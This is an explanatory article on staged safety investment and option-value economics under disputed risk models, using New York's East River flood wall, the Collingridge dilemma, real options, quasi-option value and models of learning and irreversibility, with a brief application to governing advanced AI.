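# Staged safety investment and hedging under disputed risk models

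## The decision: protecting against a harm whose likelihood is disputed

Staged safety investment is a way of protecting against a harm when experts disagree about how likely or severe it is. The decision-maker takes some protective steps now and sizes them so that it can extend, relax or drop them later, depending on new evidence. Much of the practical experience with this approach comes from flood defence.

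In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy pushed the East River over its bulkhead and two blocks into Manhattan. The storm killed 43 people in New York and cut off power to much of the island below 34th Street for nearly four days. Seven years later the city had to decide how high to build a flood wall along that shore. The New York City Office of Management and Budget's *Joint ROD and Findings Statement* (2019) sets out the decision. Federal flood maps gave the planners an accepted water level for a storm with a 1% chance of occurring in any year, about 11 feet above the survey datum, which is close to today's mean sea level. The planners had no accepted figure for how much the sea would rise. Arcadis' *Coastal Hydraulics Report* (2019), the engineering study behind the design, gives low, middle and high projections of 8, 16 and 30 inches for the 2050s and 15, 36 and 75 inches for 2100.

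One option was to build immediately for the worst case. The city's climate panel had described a scenario in which Antarctic ice collapses quickly and the local sea level rises 114 inches by 2100. Braneon, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *NYC Climate Risk Information 2022*, still treat that scenario as plausible, with a chance of about 3% if global emissions stay high and close to zero if they fall. Adding 114 inches to the storm level puts the water at 20.5 feet, not counting waves, which is four feet above the top of the wall the city eventually chose. That wall already stands eight or nine feet above the ground along most of its route.

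New York could also have waited a decade or two, since ice-sheet science might improve by then and let the city build the right wall once. But the city could flood in the meantime. Even if the sea does not rise at all, a flood with a 1% chance each year has a nearly 10% chance of happening at least once in ten years and about an 18% chance in twenty.

The city took a middle course and set the wall at 16.5 feet, enough for the 1% storm, its waves and 30 inches of sea-level rise. Engineers designed the foundations to carry at least two more feet of wall if monitoring shows that the sea is rising enough to require it. This staged approach is also a hedge, because it costs a little if the danger proves small and saves much if it proves large. If the sea follows the middle projection, New York will have built the wall 14 inches higher than it needed by mid-century and paid for extra foundation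 strength that it may never use.

Doing a job in stages can cost more than doing it all at once. Deltares, a Dutch institute that reviewed the New York plan, wanted two more feet of fill at the outset so that the city would not have to add it in the 2050s, according to NYC Urbanism's *East Side Coastal Resiliency* (2019). Part of the defence runs under a public park, so adding the fill later would mean digging up the park a second time.

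### Known odds and disputed models

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes argued the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always tell which of two is greater. Uncertainty of this kind is now called deep uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the term when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to set on the possible outcomes, according to the working definition quoted in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024).

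New York's sea-level projections come as percentiles, but they are weaker than risk in Knight's sense because they depend on a judgement about how to weight different scenarios. To produce the 2024 figures, Braneon and colleagues gave equal weight to three scenarios: middling emissions, high emissions, and high emissions plus fast ice loss of a kind in which the IPCC has low confidence. That weighting is reasonable, but a panel that trusted the third scenario less would have published a lower "90th percentile" from the same science.

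The sharpest dispute is about the structure of the models. Some include a process in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight after losing the floating ice shelf in front of them, then retreat faster and faster. Researchers have found no solid evidence that this happens today or happened in the geological past. But satellite surveys show fractures spreading on Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. The glacier rests on a bed that slopes downward inland, so a retreat past certain ridges might not stop. Models with and without runaway ice loss can fit the same past records and still differ by several feet in the sea level rise they project. One group substantially lowered its prominent estimate for 2100 in 2021, after improving the physics in its model.

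People can also agree on a model but dispute its inputs, and the main disputed input here is future emissions. The IPCC judged that policies in force by the end of 2020 would lead to emissions closer to the middling path than to the high one. Braneon and colleagues still kept the high path, partly because governments have since gone back on some of those policies.

Two officials with identical forecasts may still want different flood walls because they have different values. One may care more about preventing a rare catastrophe, while the other cares more about the budget or the view of the river. When New York planned for the high projection instead of the middle one, it was deciding how much risk to accept, which sea-level measurements could not settle.

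Better measurement can narrow disputes over inputs and sometimes over structure, but it rarely settles disputes over values, which is a good part of the appeal of staging. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* contrasts two ways of advising governments. In the older approach, experts first agree on a prediction and then derive policy from it, which tempts them to sound surer than they are. The newer approach looks for actions that people can accept without agreeing on the underlying truth. A New Yorker who expects 16 inches of sea-level rise and one who fears 75 could both vote for a 16.5-foot wall on strong foundations, because it is adequate for the lower forecast and can be raised if the sea rises further.

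### Degrees of reversibility

A mistake matters more the harder it is to undo, and reversibility is a matter of degree. Sandy's damage ranged from power outages, which ended within days, to deaths, which can't be undone. The city also removed 258 salt-poisoned trees from East River Park in 2014, and replacements need decades to reach the same size. Sea level rise is nearly irreversible too, because once the sea has risen, it will stay high for thousands of years.

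Protective measures also vary in how easily they can be undone. For practical purposes, an act is irreversible when nobody can undo it or when undoing it would cost a great deal compared with what is at stake. The New York design includes floodgates that crews can close before a storm and open the next day. It also includes a steel wall buried beneath a raised park, which the city could remove only by tearing up the park. If the wall proved unnecessary, most of the money and land spent on it would be lost, as property is in a flood. An argument that appeals only to the irreversibility of the harm is therefore incomplete, because the protection may be irreversible too.

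David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, tried to make this measurable. Genus and Stirling (2018) reconstruct his scheme in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A decision's "control cost" is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. Collingridge also considered the time needed to discover and correct the mistake. When nobody could estimate the control cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if they fail. A sea wall has most of the features he treated as warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times (the delay between deciding on something and having it work), large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

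Collingridge also saw that caution can lock people in. In one of Collingridge's examples, energy planners built generous capacity in case demand grew. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the planners took this as proof that they had been right to build. Collingridge called this pattern the "hedging circle". A flood wall could start a similar circle if it encouraged more people to live behind it, since each new building would strengthen the case for a higher wall.

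### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge is best known for a problem stated in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but doesn't understand its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The standard illustration was the motor car, whose design and use a government could easily have changed in 1908, when it could not have foreseen the smog.

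Some technologies have been controlled well since 1980, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that none ever can be. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, sorts the successes by what made them possible. In some cases, the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. Exhaust gases react the same way whatever engine produces them, so regulators knew what to look for. They acted only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but the cars did get cleaner. In other cases, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge was poor but control was good because a limited number of competent operators ran the systems and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

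Cleaning up late works only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime, according to the same article. The cases it lists as having gone badly involve newly discovered ways of doing harm, risks that depend on how people and politics respond to an innovation, or capabilities so broad and loosely defined that nobody can say where the technology begins and ends.

Collingridge's answer was to put less effort into prediction and more into staying able to correct mistakes. He advised keeping several options open, preferring small units to large ones, continuing to monitor after the decision, and distrusting experts who have a stake in the outcome. Much current advice is similar. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators, by default, review and revise rules for new technologies as they learn more. It adds that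 companies and users may respond to a rule by looking for ways around it, a difficulty that does not arise with sea walls.

Advice to proceed by small, correctable steps has a limit. Collingridge thought that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, but some defences, such as walls, protect almost nobody until they are complete.

### Four conditions for staging

Deciding in stages is better than deciding once only if useful evidence will arrive before the harm becomes unavoidable, someone will act on it, and the early steps keep later choices open. If any of these conditions fails, the value of being able to choose later, which economists call option value, shrinks or disappears.

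New evidence is useful when it could change the decision, and not everything scientists learn could do that. New York's sea-level projections have improved. The range for the 2050s was 8 to 30 inches in the figures the wall's designers used, and it is 12 to 23 inches in the 2024 figures. (The two sets use different baselines and methods, so not all of the narrowing reflects learning.) Yet the whole newer range lies below the 30 inches the wall already allows for, so it gives the city no reason to build higher soon. News about the Antarctic ice would give it one, but specialists still disagree about the ice.

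When to decide on a flood defence depends on how long it will take to plan and build. In *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a study of the Thames Estuary, the planners set the decision point that many years before the water is expected to reach a dangerous level. New York took seven years after Hurricane Sandy to reach a formal decision, and then expected to wait until 2023 for the protection. London's plan allows more time. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* calls for a decision by 2040 on a successor to the present Thames Barrier, so that it can be working by 2070. Evidence found in 2045, however good, would come too late to inform that decision.

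The third condition is about institutions. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews its indicators every five years and its plan every ten. After the first full review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Fisheries are a less encouraging example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* retells Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that governments overfish even where laws forbid it, because political pressure leads officials to interpret every uncertainty about the stock optimistically. More data does not solve this problem, because the problem is how officials use the data.

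The New York foundations show how far an early step can keep choices open. With two extra feet, the wall could cope with roughly 54 inches of sea-level rise. The 2024 projections for 2100 put the 75th percentile at 50 inches and the 90th at 65, so the higher wall would be enough for most of the projected outcomes, but not for the worst tenth or for 114 inches. If the ice collapses, New York will need a different defence and will have to start on it early.

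Advanced AI is a hard case for all four conditions. Forecasts of its dangers range from negligible to catastrophic, with little agreement on what evidence would settle the dispute. The technology also changes faster than governments do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the US Congress can take several years to act, while models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Competing developers have reasons to discount bad news. Once businesses depend on a model, or anyone can download a copy, few of the earlier choices remain.

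## What it is worth to keep a choice open

Keeping a choice open usually means giving something up. New York paid for foundations stronger than its wall needs today, and a city that puts off building a wall goes unprotected in the meantime. Economists have two methods for working out when the sacrifice is worthwhile. Environmental economists developed one to decide when to leave wild land alone, and investment theorists developed the other to decide when a firm should build a factory.

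Both methods correct the same mistake, which is to ignore that acting now can give up the chance to decide later with better information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) illustrates this with a government that plans to dig a canal through Everglades National Park. An analyst would normally calculate the canal's net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits minus the building costs and the lost value of the park, with later sums counting for less than the same sums today. The analyst would recommend the canal if the NPV is above zero. But the government can still dig next year if it waits, whereas it can't restore the park after digging. The analyst has left the loss of that choice out of the costs.

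### Wild land and factories

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked this out for projects that do lasting damage to the environment. The extra value of postponing an irreversible act in order to learn before deciding became known as quasi-option value (QOV). It is called "quasi" because "option value" already had another meaning in environmental economics, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Quasi-option value is never negative, and even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count it, whereas the older kind of option value depends on people's dislike of risk and can be negative.

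*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) estimates the value of keeping a choice open in a partly invented case. In the 1970s, a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a perennial wild relative of corn. Breeders might use it to produce a corn that grows back every year, but only if nobody has cleared the land where it grows. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit and development a 90% chance. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, so a planner who compared only these averages would see no reason to wait. Yet the option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information, was $0.328 billion, because research might show that the plant was worth more than the developed land. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate benefits of development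 exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

Investment theorists borrowed the idea of an option from finance, where it means the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a set price. According to *Real Options Analysis*, Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977 for practical investments that leave room for learning and changes of plan. A firm that could build a factory holds such an option and uses it up by building. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*, therefore counts the lost option as part of the cost of the investment, in a passage quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*.

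Fisher believed that the two traditions defined the same quantity. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases, and Fisher accepted the correction, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

### A launch decision in numbers

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines both values in one two-period model. In period one, the planner either acts, which can't be undone, or waits and chooses again in period two, after the uncertainty has cleared.

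Suppose the decision is whether to launch a new technology. Launching yields 10 at once. In period two it yields a further 30 if the technology is benign and causes a loss of 150 if it is harmful. Waiting gives up the 10 and reveals which case holds. The chance of harm is 10%, and all later sums are already in today's values. The planner can then expect the following:

- Launch now: 10 + (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 150) = 22.
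- Never launch: 0.
- Wait, learn nothing and launch anyway: (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 150) = 12.
- Wait, learn the truth and launch only if the technology is benign: (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27.

The NPV is 22, the difference in value between launching now and never launching. A planner who asks only whether the NPV is above zero will launch.

That planner has treated the choice as now or never. Being able to launch later is worth 12 even if no new information arrives, and Traeger calls this the simple option value (SOV). It can't fall below zero, because a planner who doesn't want to launch later can choose never to launch. Learning raises the value of waiting from 12 to 27, and the increase of 15 is the quasi-option value. It comes from the one-in-ten chance that the planner discovers the harm and avoids a loss of 150.

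Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value (NPV) of acting exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value (QOV) and the simple option value (SOV). Here the NPV is 22, the QOV is 15 and the SOV is 12. Since 22 is less than 27, the planner should wait.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) measures how much the planner gains from having the right to wait. With that right, the best available choice is worth 27. If the planner had to choose between now and never, the best choice would be worth 22. The DPOV is the difference, 5. Whenever it is above zero the planner should wait, and when it is zero the ordinary NPV test gives the right answer. In general terms:

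- QOV = (wait and learn) − (wait without learning)
- SOV = (wait without learning) − (never act)
- DPOV = the larger of (act now) and (wait and learn) − the larger of (act now) and (never act)

"Wait without learning" means the better of acting later and never acting, judged on what the planner knows today.

The figures change with the chance of harm:

| Chance of harm | NPV of launching now | QOV | SOV | QOV + SOV | DPOV | Better choice |
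|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 7.5 | 21 | 28.5 | 0 | Launch |
| 10% | 22 | 15 | 12 | 27 | 5 | Wait |
| 20% | 4 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 20 | Wait |
| 30% | −14 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 21 | Wait |

At a 5% chance of harm, learning is still worth 7.5, but the planner does better to launch, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in reply to a critic who had confused the value of learning with the net benefit of preservation. They quoted Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible act may still be the right one.

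Waiting costs the planner 10 for certain and saves 150 with probability p, the chance of harm. It is therefore better when 150p is more than 10, which means when p exceeds 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The NPV of launching stays above zero until p reaches 2 in 9, or about 22%. Between those two figures, the ordinary test leads the planner to launch when waiting would be better.

The later gain of 30 doesn't appear in the break-even calculation because the planner collects it either way if the technology is benign. If the gain were 300, launching would be worth 265 and waiting 270, so waiting would still be better by 5. The timing depends on how bad the bad outcomes are, which Ben Bernanke named the "bad news principle", as Maoz recounts. Bernanke's rule, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is to invest only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting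 is worth. In the example, deferring costs 10 and the information is worth 15.

Information is worth most to a planner who, without it, would be indifferent between launching late and never launching. In the example, this happens when the chance of harm is 1 in 6, where QOV peaks at 25. At lower risk the planner would launch anyway, so learning helps only if it reveals harm, which becomes less likely as the risk falls. At higher risk the planner would not launch, so learning helps only if it reveals that the technology is benign, which becomes less likely as the risk rises.

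Economists disagree about which measure is more useful. Traeger finds the DPOV simpler as a decision rule but prefers the QOV and SOV for seeing what is at stake, since they separate the value of learning from the value of merely acting later. *Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* favours the DPOV for applied work, where it finds limited use for the QOV. The paper recalculates Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to 100 or 300, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 and waiting a year is worth 773, so the DPOV is 173. The QOV is 227. Both measures lead to the same decision, as they must when the planner applies them correctly.

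The launch example is set up to favor waiting. The planner learns the truth for certain, whereas real tests are sometimes wrong. If waiting revealed nothing, QOV would be zero, waiting would be worth 12, and the planner should launch. The example also assumes that no harm occurs during the wait, that the planner has no safeguard to buy, and that the technology is either fully launched or not launched at all. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some of the theory's conclusions need modifying when development can be partial. When the irreversible act is itself protective, such as building a sea wall, its sunk cost is a reason to delay the protection.

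### How far benefits must exceed costs

In the launch example, all the news arrives at once. More often it arrives gradually, and the planner has to decide when prospects look good enough to go ahead. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem for a firm that can build a project at any time, at a fixed cost I. V is the present value of what the finished project would earn. The firm knows today's V, but V rises and falls by random percentages over time, a process called geometric Brownian motion.

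The best policy is to wait until V reaches some hurdle H and then invest. A higher hurdle means a larger profit, H − I, but a longer wait for it. McDonald and Siegel show that the wait shrinks the expected present value of the profit by a factor of (V/H)ᵇ, so the right to invest is worth (H − I) × (V/H)ᵇ today. The value of H that makes this as large as possible is

H = I × b/(b − 1).

The number b is the solution greater than 1 of the equation

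½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility (the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage changes). The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The firm misses this income while it waits.

Suppose the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. The middle term vanishes, which leaves 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04. Then b(b − 1) = 2, so b = 2 and the hurdle is twice the cost. A project that costs 100 should start only when its expected earnings are worth at least 200. If they are worth 100 today, the NPV of investing now is zero, but the right to invest later is worth (200 − 100) × (100/200)² = 25.

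These numbers are ordinary; McDonald and Siegel note that the volatility of the stock market as a whole is about 20%. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), they assume investors who dislike risk but spread their holdings widely, and again find that waiting until benefits are twice the cost is optimal under reasonable assumptions.

The hurdle is sensitive to its inputs, however. With the same interest and payout rates, it falls to 1.4 times the cost if volatility is 10% and rises to 3.7 times if volatility is 40%. Raising the payout rate to 8%, with volatility back at 20%, lowers the hurdle to 1.4 because waiting means forgoing more income. The risk that the opportunity will vanish also justifies investing sooner. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant chance of the project's value suddenly dropping to zero works like a higher interest rate. If that chance is 4% a year and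 V's expected growth remains zero, the hurdle falls from 2 to about 1.6.

The manager of a portfolio of oil wells can estimate volatility from past prices. When experts disagree about the model itself, they have no agreed σ to put into the equation, so one expert may advise 1.4 and another 3.7. The formula still supports a margin above break-even for irreversible acts, but it can't settle how wide the margin should be.

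Evidence on the size of option values in environmental policy is limited and mixed. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, 158 respondents placed a high value on being able to learn for a year before committing themselves. They implicitly required compensation for giving up that year equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements.

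### Staged investment as a chain of options

A staged project is a series of options in which each payment buys the right to decide on the next one. Suppose a firm must spend 10 on research, then 30 on a prototype, then 100 on a plant. The plant will earn 250 if the research and the prototype both succeed, and nothing otherwise. Each has a 50% chance of success. We ignore interest for simplicity.

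Working backward from the last stage gives the project's value. A firm with a working prototype can spend 100 to earn 250, a gain of 150. A firm with successful research can therefore spend 30 on a 50% chance of 150, for an expected gain of 75 − 30 = 45. At the outset, the firm can spend 10 on a 50% chance of 45, for an expected gain of 22.5 − 10 = 12.5, so it should begin.

If the firm had to commit all 140 at the start, it would have a one-in-four chance of earning 250. That is worth 62.5 on average, so the firm would lose an average of 77.5. The difference of 90 between the two plans is the money the firm saves on average by stopping when a stage fails.

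Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, study investment programmes of this kind. They find that uncertainty deters spending more strongly when the firm can reconsider at each step. The New York wall has fewer steps. Its stronger foundations gave the city the option to add two feet later.

### When a sequence of steps is not an option

All of this depends on somebody stopping the project when it goes badly. Suppose the firm in the example might carry on through all three stages whatever happens, because nobody has the will to cancel. If the chance of that is more than about 14%, the project loses money on average and the firm shouldn't start it.

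Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that managers often overlook that paying in instalments does not by itself create an option. The flexibility comes from being able to abandon the project after bad news. An analyst who assumes clean exits that never happen will approve projects that destroy value.

Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why it is hard to abandon a project. An experiment can show that a technology works but not that it never will, since more time, more money or a different market might still rescue it. Most business projects also have no deadline, whereas a stock option expires on a fixed date. People within a firm also want different things. An executive with twenty projects can drop one fairly easily, but the manager who runs that project may lose a career over it. Managers at one high-technology firm told Adner and Levinthal of a "death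 row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but that repeatedly escaped it.

The problem is worst when the investor's own efforts produce the information. The holder of a stock option cannot influence the share price, nor can a flood planner influence the sea. But a team developing a product can always change the product, run another trial and argue that the last result no longer counts. Adner and Levinthal therefore think option reasoning suits well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a technology licence, better than open-ended research.

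Firms can impose discipline by fixing milestones, deadlines and target markets before they start. But a team that must stop when it misses a milestone will also abandon unplanned discoveries, and some of the best innovations begin that way. Other management scholars treated these difficulties as matters of implementation. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that firms face a strategic choice between abandoning projects efficiently and pursuing unexpected discoveries, which better management can't remove. A business looking for new products may lose too many discoveries under strict stopping rules. Such rules are easier to accept for a protective measure or a hazardous launch, where the main purpose of stopping is to avoid a large loss.

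A later decision is also of little use if the early step can already do the full damage. The buyer of a stock option can lose only what the option cost, and some trial steps have a similar limit. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper gives the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They agree that the case for some development is stronger when information comes only from going ahead, though how much stronger depends on how large a trial is needed to learn anything.

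The launch example shows why the limit matters. Suppose the planner can learn whether the technology is harmful only by releasing it at a tenth of full scale, which yields 1 instead of 10 in period one. If the possible harm shrinks in proportion, from 150 to 15, the trial is worth 1 + 27 − 1.5 = 26.5, which is better than the 22 from a full launch. If even a small release can cause the full loss of 150, the trial is worth 1 + 27 − 15 = 13. The planner would do better to launch fully, because the trial runs the same risk for a tenth of the early benefit.

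## When expecting to learn argues for more protection now, and when for less

In the launch example, nobody could undo the launch, so the prospect of learning was a reason to hold back. But money spent on protection can also be hard to recover, which is a reason to learn more before buying it. The prospect of learning can therefore favour more protection now or less, depending on which mistake is harder to reverse and, in some problems, on people's attitudes to risk.

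### Harm that accumulates and protection that is sunk

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake that receives sewage. Nutrients in the sewage feed algae, which crowd out desirable fish such as trout. If the town later treats its sewage, the algae remain plentiful for some time because they have absorbed the nutrients and recycle them when they sink. The trout may never return if another species has taken their place. The town can stop treating its sewage if it learns that the lake was safe, but if it waits and loses the trout, it cannot get them back by treating the sewage later. Because of this asymmetry, Fisher and Hanemann argue, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for early control.

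The asymmetry is weaker if the town has to build an expensive treatment plant. It can switch the plant off but can't get its money back, so the cost is "sunk". Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, compares this cost with the "sunk benefit" of preventing lasting damage. The sunk cost is a reason to wait for more information before adopting a policy, and the sunk benefit is a reason to adopt it sooner. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so it can favour acting too early or too late. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) analyses how a society that expects to learn may want to emit less, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting capital. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning clearly lowered initial emissions only when the policy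 had no sunk cost. With a partly sunk cost, it could raise or lower them.

In Pindyck's example, a pollutant does $20 of damage a year per accumulated ton, and 2% of the stock decays each year. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and ending those emissions permanently would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. At a 4% interest rate, the avoided damage is worth $2.5 billion, so adopting the policy now has a net present value of $0.5 billion. But the damage per ton changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20%, which makes being able to adopt the policy later worth $0.78 billion. Because this is more than the value of adopting it now, society should wait until the annual damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the $16 at which it should act if there were no uncertainty.

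The more slowly a pollutant decays, the lower the damage at which society should act at once instead of waiting. Pindyck's formula puts this threshold at about $32 a ton if 2% of the pollutant decays each year, and about $21 if none does. At a damage of $25 a ton, society should therefore wait in the first case and act at once in the second.

In Pindyck's models, greater uncertainty always means more delay, even when the pollution is permanent, because adopting the policy commits society to the cost of lower emissions forever, while a short delay adds only that period's emissions. Pindyck concedes that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme. Saphores and Carr (1999) also study a pollutant that accumulates and an investment that is sunk, but they find that society should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough. When uncertainty is small, they find no simple rule.

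Studies of climate policy disagree too. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* finds that the irreversibility of the environmental damage usually outweighs that of the investment. But Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, added learning to an existing model of warming and found that expecting better information justified less abatement today. The working-paper version reports this result for most of the parameter values they tried. A planner therefore can't assume that expecting to learn justifies more protection now just because the damage is irreversible. Whether it does depends on how long the harm lasts and how much of the protective spending is sunk.

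### Epstein's condition

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for how learning affects a decision made today. Suppose the decision is how much of a possibly harmful good to consume. Each extra unit consumed now changes how well off people can be later, by an amount that depends on what they will then believe about the harm.

Better research makes later beliefs more spread out. If people now put the chance of serious harm at 50%, a useful study might move it to 40% or to 60%. The average stays at 50%, since nobody can predict today which way the study will come out. Under Epstein's condition, people should consume less now if this spread lowers the average future value of an extra unit consumed today, and more if it raises that value.

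In symbols, let c₁ be consumption today and p the later beliefs. J(c₁, p) is the highest expected well-being that people can reach in the second period, given c₁ and p. Write J′ for the change in J from one more unit of c₁. If u is the well-being from consuming today, the best c₁ satisfies

u′(c₁) + E[J′(c₁, p)] = 0,

where E is the average over everything the research might find. The condition is then:

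- Any improvement in research lowers the best c₁ if and only if J′ is concave in p.
- Any improvement in research raises the best c₁ if and only if J′ is convex in p.

A function is concave in p if the average of its values at 40% and 60% is no higher than its value at 50%, and the same holds for every other spread of beliefs. It is convex if the average is no lower.

The condition is exact but hard to use, because the shape of J′ depends on how people will change their behaviour after the research. Epstein also gave sufficient conditions for a clear answer, but Ulph and Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming doesn't meet them.

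### A harmful stock and better research

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) worked out when expecting to learn more is a reason for more protection now, and when for less, if harm builds up with exposure. Asbestos is one of their examples, since the risk of disease appears to grow with the length of exposure.

Their model has two periods. In the first, people consume an amount c₁ of a good that may be toxic, and a fraction d of it remains as a harmful stock. In the second, they consume a further c₂, which brings the stock to C = dc₁ + c₂. Each unit of the stock then does damage x, measured in lost consumption. Nobody knows x at the start, but researchers publish a finding y between the two periods, and people revise their beliefs before choosing c₂. The planner chooses c₁ to maximise

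u(c₁) + E[the highest expected value of v(c₂ − xC), given y],

where v measures well-being in the second period.

Suppose two societies have the same beliefs about x today, but one expects better research. Should that society consume less in the first period?

An extra unit consumed today adds d units to the later stock. To keep the stock at the level they would otherwise choose, people must then consume d units less in the second period. The cost of consuming today is therefore d times the average marginal well-being in the second period, meaning the value of one more unit of consumption at that time. Better research changes this cost in two ways:

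- People who know more make better choices and can expect to be better off. An extra unit is then worth less to them, so they can afford to consume more today. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect.
- People also respond more strongly to what they learn, for example by consuming much more after good news. Seen from today, this makes second-period well-being more uncertain, and some people will want to prepare for that by consuming less now. This is the precautionary effect.

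### Risk aversion and prudence

Which of the two effects is stronger depends on the shape of v. Risk aversion is a preference for receiving a gamble's average outcome for certain over taking the gamble. Its usual measure is absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where primes denote derivatives. Prudence is the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. Miles Kimball introduced its measure, P = −v‴/v″, in 1990. The two need separate measures because a person can dislike risk without saving more in response to it.

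Gollier and colleagues find that better research should reduce consumption today only if prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion:

P ≥ 2A.

The precautionary effect grows with P and the wealth effect grows with A. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to a standard family of functions in which 1/A is linear in consumption. For any v outside that family, some risks and some kinds of research provably push consumption up and others push it down. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, also find that the effect of future information is generally ambiguous, and they identify the special models in which it isn't.

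The condition that prudence, P, is at least twice absolute risk aversion, A, is easy to check when relative risk aversion is constant, meaning that people feel the same about gambling a given share of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. If relative risk aversion is g and total consumption is w, then A = g/w and P = (g + 1)/w, so P ≥ 2A when g ≤ 1. For example, the condition holds at g = 0.5, where P = 1.5/w and 2A = 1/w, but fails at g = 2, where P = 3/w and 2A = 4/w.

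Gollier and colleagues ran simulations in which people also have 100 units of other consumption in each period and 90% of the harmful good persists. The damage per unit of stock is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal chances. At 0.8, consuming more of the good in the second period is still worthwhile, and at 1.15 it isn't. Suppose that research will move the chance of the higher damage from 50% to either 40% or 60%. Solving the model gives these amounts for the best consumption today:

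| Relative risk aversion | No research | Research, stock removable | Research, stock not removable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

In the middle column, people can take the good back out of the environment after bad news. In this case, the prospect of research cuts consumption by a fifth when relative risk aversion is 0.5, makes no difference at 1, and raises consumption by about a tenth at 2. Epstein's condition gives the same direction of change. With c₁ held fixed, the research raises the expected future loss from a unit consumed today by about 2% in the first row and lowers it by about 1% in the last row.

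More risk-averse people consume less in every column. The condition P ≥ 2A only determines how the prospect of research should change the amount of protection, so a society that doesn't meet it may still have good reason to protect itself heavily.

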